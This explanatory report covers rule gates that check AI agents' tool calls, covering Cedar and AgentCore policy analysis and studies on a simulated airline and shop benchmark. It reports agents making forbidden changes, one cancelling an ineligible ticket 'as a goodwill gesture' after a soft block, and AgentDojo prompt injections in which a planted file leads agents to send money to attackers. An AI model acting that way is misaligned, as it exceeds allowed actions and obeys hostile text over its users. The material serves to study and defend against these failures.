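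The tests still missed bugs. The most worrying was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group, because many access rules depend on it. The tests also failed to find the validator bug that the proofs had exposed, since random inputs almost never triggered it. A rough calculation shows how this happens. If one input in a billion triggers a bug, a run of ten million inputs misses it with probability

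(1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99

A year of such daily runs would still have about a 3 percent chance of missing it. A proof covers every case, but only for the properties someone thought to state and the version they proved them for.

### Finding mistakes in the rules

Cedar's security guide makes the development team responsible for evaluating rules correctly and the user responsible for writing the right ones. Software can still find some mistakes in the rules because Cedar has no loops or stored state. Without loops, each rule is a finite combination of comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not", which a program can translate into a logical formula with exactly the same meaning. In a general-purpose language such as Python, a loop may run any number of times, and no method can determine for every program whether it will ever return "allow".

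Cedar's analysis tool passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Such a proof is stronger than testing because it covers every possible request.

AWS gives an example with two rules about customer tiers. One permits Gold customers' refunds under 100 dollars. The other forbids refunds under 500 dollars to Gold and Platinum customers. A Gold customer's refund could go through only if

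amount < 100 and not (amount < 500)

No number satisfies both conditions, so the permit rule has no effect. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, and whoever wrote the forbid rule probably meant "over 500".

The same method finds rules that can never apply. AWS's example requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". The method also finds rules that always apply, such as one that gives a discount when the quantity is at least 100 or below 100.

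Comparing two versions of a policy is perhaps the most useful check, since people edit rules far more often than they write them from scratch. The solver looks for a request with this property:

new(r) = allow and old(r) = deny

Cedar's tool compares two versions of a policy and checks whether the new one permits anything that the old one refused. In AWS's example, a shop gives bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old version refused. The tool reports that the new version is "more permissive" for discounts and equivalent for refunds. Citigroup loosened its price limit in a similar way in March 2020, and a warning would at least have brought the change to someone's attention.

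None of these checks can detect whether a rule matches its author's intent. *Understanding Cedar policies* states that refunds must be "$500 or less", but its rule requires an amount under 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The analysis would not flag this rule, because it contradicts nothing and has an effect. A test with an amount of 500 would find the mistake in seconds, provided the tester took the expected answer from the written policy and not from the code.

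### Drafting a rule and trying it out

Administrators can also describe a rule in English and have a language model write the Cedar. AgentCore first validates the draft against the schema, which catches invented tools and attributes. It then runs the analysis described above and uses any error it finds to guide a correction. AWS reports that this loop significantly improves accuracy but gives no figure. A draft that passes both checks can still misstate the policy, as the 500-dollar rule does, so somebody has to read it. AWS also tells authors to verify that the generated rules match their requirements.

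The analysis is also partly optional. One of AWS's sample commands rejects a new rule if the checks find a problem, while another ignores all findings. Someone who copies the second loses the protection without noticing.

AgentCore can also log policy decisions without blocking calls, and AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two separate settings for this. One applies to a single rule, which AgentCore evaluates and logs while the other rules continue to block calls. The other applies to the whole engine and overrides the settings on individual rules. When the engine is set to log only, the gateway lets every call through, including those that an active rule forbids.

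For each rule on trial, AgentCore counts the decisions that would have changed if the rule had been active. AWS treats a sustained zero as a sign that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. A zero can mislead, though, because AgentCore evaluates each trial rule against the active rules only. Suppose a shop tries out two new rules together, one that permits store credit and one that forbids store credit above 100 dollars. No active rule permits store credit yet, so the forbid rule changes no decision and its count stays at zero. Once both are active, the forbid rule may block many calls a day. The count also doesn't cover kinds of request that nobody made during the trial, and forbid rules are often meant to block those.

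AWS now lets rules use its content filters (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026), which gives the trial mode another use. For example, a filter scores a text for violence, and a rule can forbid the call if the score exceeds 0.7. An administrator can collect scores in trial mode for a few weeks, have people label a sample and then choose the threshold. Cedar's comparison with 0.7 is exact, but the score is another model's estimate, so these rules involve uncertainty that rules about amounts and dates avoid.

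### Rules about earlier actions

The refund rule still allows two refunds of 450 dollars on one coat, because Cedar evaluates each request separately. In summer 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood can require that an event has already happened, limit how often an action occurs, or cap a running total.

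Such rules are easy to get slightly wrong. InfoQ recounts AWS's example of a 5,000-dollar cap on transfers, in which an agent sends three transfers of 2,000 dollars at the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, for a total of 6,000 dollars, because none has completed yet. A rule that differs by one word, adding up requested transfers instead, blocks the third.

Dogwood would not reliably fix the coat refund either. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history covers one session, that the caller chooses the session's identifier, and that a rule can look back at most 24 hours. The refund total would therefore restart at zero for a customer who returns the next day, or on every call if the agent's program opens a new session each time. It would be better for the interceptor to look up the total already refunded in the shop's payment records. If two requests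 arrive at the same time, both lookups could still return zero, so the payment service should also enforce the cap when it moves the money.

Cedar's formal analysis also doesn't cover rules about past events, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language to keep ordinary Cedar rules analysable. LeanGuard, a research system, does come with proofs for rules about past events. AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen, but by Schneider's result, a gate that can only refuse actions cannot enforce them.

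### Traffic that does not pass the gateway

AgentCore evaluates only the calls that reach its gateway, so the shop itself has to close any other route to the payment service. The gateway can hold the credentials for each tool, which lets the shop keep them from the agent and set the payment service to accept requests only from the gateway.

Policy in AgentCore also leaves some requests that pass through the gateway unchecked. MCP lets a server offer an agent tools, prompts and resources (data such as files), but Policy checks only tools, and the gateway always lets requests for the other two through. If a shop forbids the tool that looks up other customers' orders but its server also offers the order list as a resource, the agent can still read the list.

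The gateway also hides tools that the rules would never let the user call. AWS says this removes a class of risk, because a model can't request a tool it doesn't know about. The added protection is limited, since the gateway would refuse those calls anyway. The gateway still shows any tool that the rules allow in some circumstances, so an agent limited to refunds under $500 can see the refund tool and request a $5,000 refund.

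## Four hand-written checks on an airline booking agent

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured how a few rules like the example refund rules in AWS's documentation affect an agent at work. They used four short Python functions to check the agent's tool calls before the calls ran in a simulated airline system, and the share of tasks that a small OpenAI model completed correctly rose from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. Their audit also found that 95 percent of one function's refusals were wrong.

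### The simulated airline

The airline is part of τ²-bench (tau-squared bench), a test of how well AI agents handle customer service under a written policy. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a database with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has 12 tools, six of which change the database. A second language model plays the customer and follows a script for each of 50 tasks.

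The cancellation policy is typical. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent must hand the case to a human. Otherwise, the agent may cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling.

The cancellation tool checks none of this, as the policy warns the agent. Reddy and colleagues call such a tool policy-permissive because it carries out any well-formed call. A self-enforcing tool checks each call against the policy and returns an error if the call breaks it. The online shop in the same benchmark has self-enforcing tools, including a cancellation tool that refuses any order that is no longer pending.

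When a conversation ends, the scorer compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), who introduced the original version of the test in *τ-bench*, acknowledge that a run can pass this comparison and still break the policy, for example if the agent never asked the customer to confirm.

It is sometimes unclear whether a run broke the policy. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which a customer asked to cancel a ticket that did not qualify for cancellation. The agent upgraded the ticket to business class, which made it eligible, and then cancelled it. The scorer gave full credit. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation, but the written policy seems to allow both steps. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) also report, in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, that the reference solution in their version of the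 task makes the same upgrade. A gate that checks each call against the written policy would allow both steps, so if the airline considers this a loophole, it has to change the policy.

The benchmark has had other faults. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark*, a page on a leaderboard for AI agents, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys. Reddy and colleagues used a corrected set. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, which made the task impossible in 13 of 100 airline conversations that Barres and colleagues reviewed. Such faults affect runs with and without gates, so the comparison between the two is more reliable than either score.

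### What the gates read

Reddy and colleagues first ran every task five times without gates, using gpt-4o-mini. The model failed 176 of the 250 runs. In 78 percent of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error.

The paper describes these failures as silent, but probably not all of them violated the policy. The database is also wrong if the agent books the wrong flight or leaves out a change the customer was entitled to. A gate that checks eligibility cannot catch those mistakes.

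Each gate is a function of the same form as the refund gate:

| Gate | Calls it checks | What it reads | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation | Ticket class, booking time, insurance, flights already flown | Cancellations that do not qualify |
| Baggage | Changing the number of bags | Ticket class, membership level, current bags | Wrong charges and removed bags |
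| Passenger count | Changing passenger details | Current number of passengers | Any change in the number |
| Read before write | Any change to a record | The agent's earlier lookups | Changes to records the agent has not looked up |

The gates run in order, and the first one to block an action returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else. None of the gates calls a model or writes to the database.

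The cancellation gate can check the database for whether a customer has insurance, but not whether the insurance covers the customer's reason for cancelling, because the customer gives that reason in conversation and the cancellation call contains only the reservation number.

### Results on older and newer models

The researchers repeated the experiment with three times as many runs and new seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. They also tested the same gates on gpt-5.2.

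| Agent and tasks | Runs per condition | Passed without gates | Passed with gates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all tasks | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 |
| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini, 26 tasks where a gate fired | 130 | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 |
| gpt-4o-mini, 24 tasks where none fired | 120 | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 |
| gpt-5.2, all tasks | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 |

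The gain came mostly from tasks where a gate blocked an action, as we would expect if the gates caused it. The 5-point rise on the other tasks could be chance. The replication makes lucky seeds an unlikely explanation for the gain, but it used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates for that policy. They have not tested the gates on unseen tasks.

The gates also made the agent more consistent. Yao and colleagues measure consistency as pass^k, the chance that k runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate for that task is

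C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five runs and k = 5, a task counts only if every run passed. Four of the 50 tasks met that standard without gates, and 13 did with them.

In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate takes the booking time from the database, so agents with the gates passed all 16 runs, while agents without them passed at most one in 16. In another task, the agent repeatedly got the same refusal and failed all five runs.

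OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini in July 2024, so it was two years old when the study appeared. The result for gpt-5.2, released in December 2025, is weaker evidence because nobody has replicated it and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. Still, the newer model also attempted changes that the gates refused, in 43 of its 250 runs. *Soteria* reports that GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, violated the paper's rules 29 times over the 50 airline tasks.

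Not all newer models benefit, though. Zhang and colleagues built a gate from the same airline policy and tested it on two Alibaba models. With the gate, the larger model, Qwen3-235B, went from a score of 39 percent to 54 percent. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B went from 73 to 75.5 percent, which could be chance. Without the gate, the larger model had attempted something the rules forbid in 24 percent of runs, and the smaller one in 3.5 percent. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly wrong details, such as the wrong flight, in calls that the policy allowed.

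Part of the gain may also come from the message that accompanies a refusal. Reddy and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Zhang and colleagues compared four arrangements on Qwen3-235B, with 100 runs each:

| What the model received | Runs passed | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy only | 39% | 26 |
| Also the relevant facts and rules with each record | 52% | 4 |
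| Also a warning it could override by repeating the call | 49% | 8 |
| Also a refusal it could not override | 54% | 0 |

The differences in success among the last three rows could be due to chance, so information alone may account for much of the improvement. Only the hard block stopped every forbidden change. In one run with the soft block, the simulated customer insisted that an employee had already promised a cancellation. The model wrote that the reservation did not qualify, but cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture".

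### Auditing each gate

A bad gate among good ones may not show up in the total success rate, so Reddy and colleagues compared every refusal with the task's reference solution. They counted a refusal as a true block if the reference solution also avoided the change, and as a false block if the reference solution included it. Precision is the share of refusals that were true blocks. They audited the four gates and a fifth, on changes to basic economy tickets, that they left out of the main experiment.

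| Gate | Precision | True blocks among refusals | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 100% | 161 of 161 | −2 points |
| Passenger count | 100% | 9 of 9 | +4 points |
| Basic economy | 83% | 15 of 18 | +6 points |
| Read before write | 78% | 70 of 90 | +3 points |
| Baggage | 5% | 2 of 42 | +3 points |

At 5 percent precision, about 5 of every 100 refusals stop a violation, and the other 95 block a change the customer should get. The baggage gate is therefore worth having only if one wrong baggage change costs the airline more than about 19 wrongful refusals do. That seems unlikely, since an extra bag costs 50 dollars. The precision estimate is rough because it comes from only 42 refusals, but even 15 percent precision would mean more than five wrongful refusals for each correct one.

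The baggage rule is easy to get wrong because the free allowance depends on three membership levels and three ticket classes. An airline could have found the problem by running the gate in observe mode and having someone check its first 20 refusals.

The removal figures are harder to interpret. Removing the cancellation gate lowered success by only 2 points. Reddy and colleagues conclude that this gate produced almost all of the gain, since it was the only one whose removal lowered success, but one would then expect a loss closer to 12 points. Removing the passenger-count gate raised success by 4 points, even though all its refusals were correct. Differences of this size may be mostly noise.

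The audit also depends on the reference solutions, which contain only the changes that each task needs. A refused change that was permitted but unnecessary therefore counts as a true block. Conversely, the read-before-write gate's 20 false blocks stopped changes that the customer should have received, but the agent may have skipped the lookup. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles rules from the same airline policy, similarly warns that a passing run can contain calls the policy forbids. An airline that audits its own gates should have someone compare a sample of refusals with the policy. It should also sample the calls that went through, because precision leaves out the violations that a gate missed.

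### The decision to fail open

If a gate crashes, the test program records the error and lets the call proceed. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that bugs in the gates would not cause false blocks. The choice is defensible in an experiment, because a crash that blocked valid changes would have lowered the score for reasons unrelated to the policy, and no real airline lost money from unchecked calls.

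In regulated use, allowing an action when its gate fails would give up the main advantage of a gate. The researchers present their gates as a guarantee that a known kind of forbidden change cannot happen, but this holds only if the gate's code runs without an error. Suppose a reservation has no booking time and the cancellation gate tries to subtract the missing value from the current time. Python raises an error, the gate lets the cancellation through, and the airline refunds a ticket that may not qualify. Cedar has the same weakness when it skips a forbid rule that produces an error. A broker whose order check worked this way would struggle to comply with the US market access rule.

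The simulated airline has a safer option when a gate crashes: it could refuse the change and transfer the customer to a human, which its agent can already do. The customer would wait longer, and someone would find out that the gate was broken.

### When a gate adds nothing

Reddy and colleagues also put gates on the benchmark's online shop, where the tools enforce many of the rules themselves. A gate that repeats a tool's own check can only add errors. On eight tasks, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 runs with the gates, down from 40 without them, a difference that could be chance. They attribute most of the drop to a bug that kept blocking calls after the agent had corrected them, even though the shop's tools would have accepted the corrected calls.

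Other tests support this. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard whose rules can refer to past events, lowered success in the retail setting by 7.9 points and raised it by 2.4 in the airline setting. In the benchmark's third setting, a phone company, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B made changes outside the reference solution in 54 percent of conversations. All of these changes were permitted but nobody had asked for them, such as switching on roaming, so a gate based on the company's records would not have blocked them.

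A developer can check for this before writing a gate by sending the tool a forbidden call in a test system. If the tool returns an error, it already enforces that rule. But the shop's policy also requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change, which appears in the conversation, not in the order records.

### Rules that depend on the conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) divides the airline policy into 43 requirements and finds that 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers, can be checked from the arguments of a call alone. The other 29, or 67.4 percent, depend on the dialogue or on an earlier lookup.

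Reddy's gates can cover more than those 14 requirements because they read the database as well as the arguments. Ten of the other 29, such as the rule against removing bags, need only a database lookup. The remaining 19, or 44 percent of all the requirements, can't be checked without the dialogue. The count also gives every requirement the same weight, although agents may break a few far more often than the rest.

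For these 19 requirements, more computation doesn't help a gate that cannot read the conversation. An agent may make exactly the same booking call after the customer has agreed and before the customer has been asked, so the gate must give the same answer both times and be wrong once. Kang and colleagues put this into a formula. Let p be the probability that a call complies with the policy, given the call and everything that came before it. If a gate that sees only the call has to estimate this probability, its average squared error is at least

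E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | call)]

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the gate read everything. The second is the error added by ignoring the history. If half of a set of identical calls follow a confirmation and half do not, p is either 1 or 0 for each call, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. A gate that always output "50 percent" would do equally well.

Their alternative, PolicyGuard, is a second language model that reads the whole conversation before each change to the database. It also receives the policy and a checklist for the tool, marks each requirement as met or not met, and allows or blocks the call. When it blocks one, it tells the agent what is missing. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, a set of generated Python checks, on three models from late 2025 or earlier and from 2026. The table gives the share of airline tasks passed in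 all four runs:

| Agent | No check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents passed every run of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. ToolGuard made two of the agents worse because it blocked legitimate changes. The second model needed the dialogue to make its judgments. In a version without the checklist, removing the dialogue made the agent fail all 104 runs of the tasks that required a change.

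The extra model costs little, between about 0.7 and 1.6 cents per conversation, but it slows the agent down. The average conversation went from 32 to 45 seconds with GPT-5.4 and from 68 to 112 seconds with Gemini. A smaller checking model removed nearly all of the delay for GPT-5.4, but the success rate fell from 58 to 52 percent.

A larger drawback is that the check can now misread its input. PolicyGuard once blocked a customer who had written "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment" because the answer was not the single word "yes". In another run it accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a fare difference, although the card's balance was too low, and only the airline's own tool stopped the payment. Customers can also try to deceive the checking model. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, the share of refusal tasks passed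 in all four runs fell from 100 to 87.5 percent, which was still better than the 75 percent without a check.

A check at the moment of the change can also come too late. The same researchers later built a system that follows the whole conversation and prompts the agent about steps it has missed. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) report that it raised the share of phone-company tasks passed in all four runs from 19 to 61 percent, while PolicyGuard reached only 20 percent. Repairing a phone often means giving the customer a series of instructions, which doesn't change the company's database and so leaves a gate nothing to check. But the version they tested is a soft block, because an agent can get a refused call through by immediately repeating it.

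An airline can combine the two kinds of check, using code for rules it can check against its records and a model for the rest. It can also make more rules checkable by code by recording information that would otherwise appear only in the conversation. For example, if customers had to press a button under a summary of the proposed change, a gate could look up a confirmation for that exact change without needing a model to interpret replies such as "please go ahead."

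## NOMOS: turning a written policy into enforced rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their four airline checks by hand. A company with a longer policy might need dozens, and someone would have to update them whenever the policy changed. A language model can translate a policy into rules much faster, but many of its rules cannot work. *NOMOS*, by Yu, Kim and Choi of the company Corners, describes a compiler that has a model propose rules and then checks them with ordinary code. With the checks switched off, 8 of the 14 rules for the simulated airline and 3 of the 5 for the online shop could not work.

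For example, the shop's policy requires agents to authenticate the customer at the start of each conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so. But agents authenticate customers by looking them up by email address, or by name and postcode, and the rule blocked those lookups too. A human employee would understand that the lookups are exempt, but a gate applies the rule as written, so no agent could have served any customer.

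### From a sentence to a rule

NOMOS works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Parse splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. Extract has the model propose rules for each clause. It does this five times, because the model's answers vary.
3. Resolve compares each proposed rule with the tools' definitions, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones. Rules that appear in only a minority of the five attempts also drop out.
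4. Materialize writes the remaining rules to a file, with a report of every repair and rejection.

A finished rule has five parts:

rule = (id, type, tools, condition, clause)

A rule's type is either forbid rule or precondition, and its clause is the policy sentence it comes from, copied word for word. Its condition must come from a fixed list of 34, which people wrote in advance for the benchmark's airline, shop and phone company. They also wrote the code that evaluates each condition, and recorded which arguments it reads and which tools can clear it. The model therefore writes no code, but matches sentences to conditions and tools by completing the phrase "block when". The compiler works out the type from the answer. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules more freely, and some of them blocked exactly what the policy permitted.

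Take the airline's sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The model proposes to block the tool that changes a reservation's flights when the ticket is basic economy. Resolve confirms that the condition is on the list, that the tool exists, and that the tool takes a reservation number, which the condition needs to find the ticket class. It also confirms that the rule does not block a tool needed to clear its own condition and that no other rule contradicts it. The result is this rule:

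```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type:       forbid
tools:      update_reservation_flights
condition:  cabin_is_basic_economy
clause:     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The rule passed every check, but it wrongly blocks some cabin upgrades. The airline lets customers with basic economy tickets upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights, and agents use the same tool for upgrades and flight changes. Yu and colleagues later ran the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. This rule blocked 15 calls, all of which changed only the cabin. At least four of these were clearly false blocks. An AI judge found other faults with the remaining 11, such as how the agent had presented the price, but the rule does not check for those faults.

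The team's own hand-written version of the rule has the same flaw, so comparing the two versions could not have exposed it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) avoided the mistake when they translated the same policy for their system, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their rule blocks the call only if the ticket is basic economy and the flights themselves are changing.

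### Rules that cannot work

The model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. Resolve found a structural defect in 29 and 7 of them, meaning that the rule named real tools but could not work properly:

| Defect | Airline | Shop | What Resolve does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a lookup needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 | Exempts the lookup |
| A confirmation is required for read-only tools | 5 | 0 | Keeps only tools that change data |
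| The condition reads an argument the tool does not take | 8 | 1 | Exempts the tool |
| No tool can fulfil the condition | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools and cannot be narrowed | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 | |

The authentication rule belongs in the first row. In the second row, the model applied the airline's confirmation clause to eight tools that only look things up or calculate, so an agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status. The fourth row includes a rule requiring authentication at the airline, which has no authentication tool.

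A missing argument can make a rule too strict or leave it with no effect. In the airline gate, a condition that cannot find its argument blocks the tool permanently, which someone would soon notice. In the version Yu and colleagues built for a different benchmark, a forbid rule with the same defect never fires, so forbidden calls go through without any error.

All these checks compare lists of names. Let T be the set of tools a candidate rule guards, W the tools that change data, R the arguments the condition reads, and E the tools that can clear the condition. The main steps are:

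```
reject if E is not empty and none of its tools exist here
if the condition is a confirmation:  T = T ∩ W
if R is not empty:  remove tools that take no argument in R from T
T = T minus E
reject if T is empty
```

The checks take milliseconds, and the gate repeats most of them whenever it loads a rule file. Repeating them also protects against mistakes in hand-edited rules.

The totals count some mistakes several times, because the model read the policy five times. For example, five of the airline candidates tied a clause about insurance to the tool for changing flights, which takes no insurance argument. A majority vote doesn't remove a mistake that the model makes consistently, so the compiler also needs the structural checks.

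Yu and colleagues first compiled the policy with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model that companies can run on their own machines. When they repeated the compilation with a stronger frontier model, it made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules read an argument that the tool did not take. It also produced the impossible authentication rule, this time for all 14 airline tools, so the gate would have refused every call without the check at loading.

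Resolve checks each rule separately, so it can miss a deadlock between two rules that are each sound. Suppose one rule blocks order lookups until the agent has verified the customer, and another blocks verification until the agent has looked up an order. Each rule passes because it doesn't block the tool that would satisfy it, but together they prevent the agent from doing either. Yu and colleagues wrote a two-rule file with this kind of fault, and their gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

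A further check could catch these deadlocks. It would start with the tools that no rule blocks, add every tool whose conditions those tools or the customer can clear, and repeat until nothing changes. No agent could ever use a tool that is still missing at the end.

### Replaying recorded conversations

Structural checks cannot detect a valid rule that does the opposite of what the policy requires. Under the phone company's policy, agents must "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request." The compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed the checks because its condition, tool and argument were all valid.

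To catch such mistakes, Yu and colleagues replay recorded conversations of an agent that had no gate. They select the runs in which the agent completed its task, and for each rule and tool they calculate:

refusal rate = calls the rule would have refused ÷ all calls to that tool

The inverted rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. About half of the successful runs contained such a request, so the rule would have disrupted many of them. The compiler had also applied the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it was correct and refused none of 44 calls. The mistake was therefore applying the condition to the payment request tool, and deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful protection.

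The replay needs no language model and no invented test cases. It resembles running a gate in observe mode but uses existing traffic, so nobody has to wait for results. After a refusal, the recording continues unchanged, whereas a real agent would try something else. The refusal rate is therefore only a warning sign. Some refusals may also be correct, since a successful run can contain forbidden calls.

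The test flags a rule if it would refuse at least 90 percent of the calls to a tool. Yu and colleagues chose 90 instead of 100 because the inverted rule had let two calls through. Because they fitted the threshold to one known mistake, it may miss others. The test flagged nothing for the airline and the shop, although the rules would have refused 5 of 6 bookings and 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of those refusals came from a strict rule on confirmations, but some came from the faulty basic economy rule. An operator would do better to have someone read a sample of the refusals from every rule that fires often.

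The test also can't flag a rule that should fire but never does, because that rule's refusal rate is zero. It doesn't work for a tool that the agent never used in a successful run, such as the airline's tool for sending compensation certificates.

### Trusted facts in practice

The NOMOS gate takes facts only from tool results and user messages, and ignores what the agent writes. If an agent states that the customer has approved a transfer, the gate does not record an approval. For rules on confirmation and authorisation, the compiler gives priority to preconditions, which block a tool call when a required fact is missing.

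Yu and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the user, telling the agent to send money to another account first. The agent tried to send 50 dollars, but the gate blocked the transfer because the user had not named that account and had never exchanged money with it.

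The agent tried to use the attacker's account or password in 183 of 432 attacked banking runs, and the gate blocked every attempt. Without a gate, 134 of 288 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote one-page policies, knowing what the attacks were. This makes the result weaker evidence than the airline and shop results, where the policies came with the benchmark.

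The gate still let some unwanted payments through, because the policy allows payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of the 288 runs under the standard attack, the agent followed the hidden instructions but sent the money to someone the user had paid before. With a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs. In one of these runs, the user had only asked a question, and the agent sent four payments of $10,000.

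Another rule required the user to have asked for the change, but it counted any payment to a known recipient as requested. An attacker might be able to become a known recipient by sending the user a small payment, which would appear in the user's history. *NOMOS* acknowledges this risk, but AgentDojo's attacks cannot test it because they only edit text in existing records.

Extracting facts from a user's message can also go wrong. In an office task, a user asked the agent to delete file 11, and the gate wrongly blocked the deletion. This led the agent to delete file 1 instead, which neither the user nor the attacker had requested. The gate allowed that deletion because the digit 1 appeared in the user's message as the number of a list item.

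### Confirmations that work only once

The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change. In NOMOS, each confirmation permits only one attempt, even if that attempt fails. In one recorded conversation, a customer approved a booking, but the airline's tool rejected the call because of a formatting error. The agent tried the same booking again without asking the customer again, and the gate blocked it. The agent told the customer that a system restriction had blocked the booking and transferred the case to a human.

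Yu and colleagues defend the refusal, arguing that a retry may differ from what the customer approved. An agent that fixes an error by itself could change the flight or the price. But this customer had agreed to the booking and had to start again with someone else because of a formatting mistake. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, and a clearer refusal message might have prompted it to.

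FORGE's airline rules go to the other extreme and accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, for any reservation, so a customer's agreement to change one booking also counts as confirmation for the others. Its shop rules are a better compromise, because an earlier confirmation remains valid only for the same order and only if the new call matches what the agent proposed.

A similar rule would have allowed the retried booking if its flights, passengers and price were unchanged. The gate should also check that the first attempt failed. If the booking succeeded but the reply was lost, a retry would book the trip twice.

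The confirmation rule accounted for most of the gate's refusals in these tests, with 61 percent of the 226 at the airline and 84 percent of the 208 at the shop.

### Violations with and without the gate

Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate checker, a set of 16 hand-written rules for the airline and 11 for the shop. The gate's own rules would have been a poor measure, since they cannot detect violations of clauses that the compiler missed. The checker examined only calls to tools that change data:

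| | Calls that ran | Violations | Rate | Rate on milder reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, no gate | 353 | 234 | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, with gate | 116 | 3 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Shop, no gate | 611 | 188 | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Shop, with gate | 582 | 40 | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The last column depends on what a customer's "yes" covers. The checker normally requires a separate confirmation for every change. On the milder reading, a customer who hears a list of planned changes and says "yes" has approved the whole list. Many people would read the policy that way, and almost half of the airline violations recorded without a gate would then no longer count as violations. The gate reduces the violation rate by a factor of 26 at the airline and 4.5 at the shop on the strict reading, and by 14 and 2.6 on the milder one.

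The number of airline calls also fell by two thirds, so the gate may have stopped useful work too. On the strict reading, the number of compliant calls (total calls minus violations) hardly changed, from 119 to 113. On the milder reading, the gate roughly halved it, from about 223 to 113. At the shop, compliant calls rose on both readings.

The agent nevertheless completed more airline tasks with the gate (47.6 percent) than without it (39.2 percent). That difference could be chance, but the improvement in the share of tasks passed in two, three or four repeated runs was statistically significant. On the shop tasks, success fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent with the gate, which could also be chance.

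Task success is a weak sign of useful work here, though. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requests the agent should refuse, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48 percent. When Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B with the gate, its success rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent, but it made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so much of the improvement may have come from making no changes.

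The gate's effect at the shop is clearer when violations are counted as well as successes. Without the gate, 52 of the 239 successful runs contained a violation that the benchmark's scorer had missed, compared with 11 of 229 with it. The share of runs that succeeded without any violation rose from 41.0 to 47.8 percent, though on the milder reading the gain was less than one point.

### Clauses that the checker misses

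The checker can also be wrong, so Yu and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 160 of the calls. It agreed with the checker only about half the time, no better than chance. They then compared the 77 disagreements over the clauses in the checker with the recorded data:

- The judge was wrong about the facts in 30 cases. For example, it ruled that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline.
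- Another 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause.
- The checker had missed a violation in three cases, and one case remained unresolved.

Those three misses showed that the checker lacked two clauses, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. After the team added both, the shop's measured violation rate with the gate rose from 3.3 to 6.9 percent, because the compiler had missed the same clauses.

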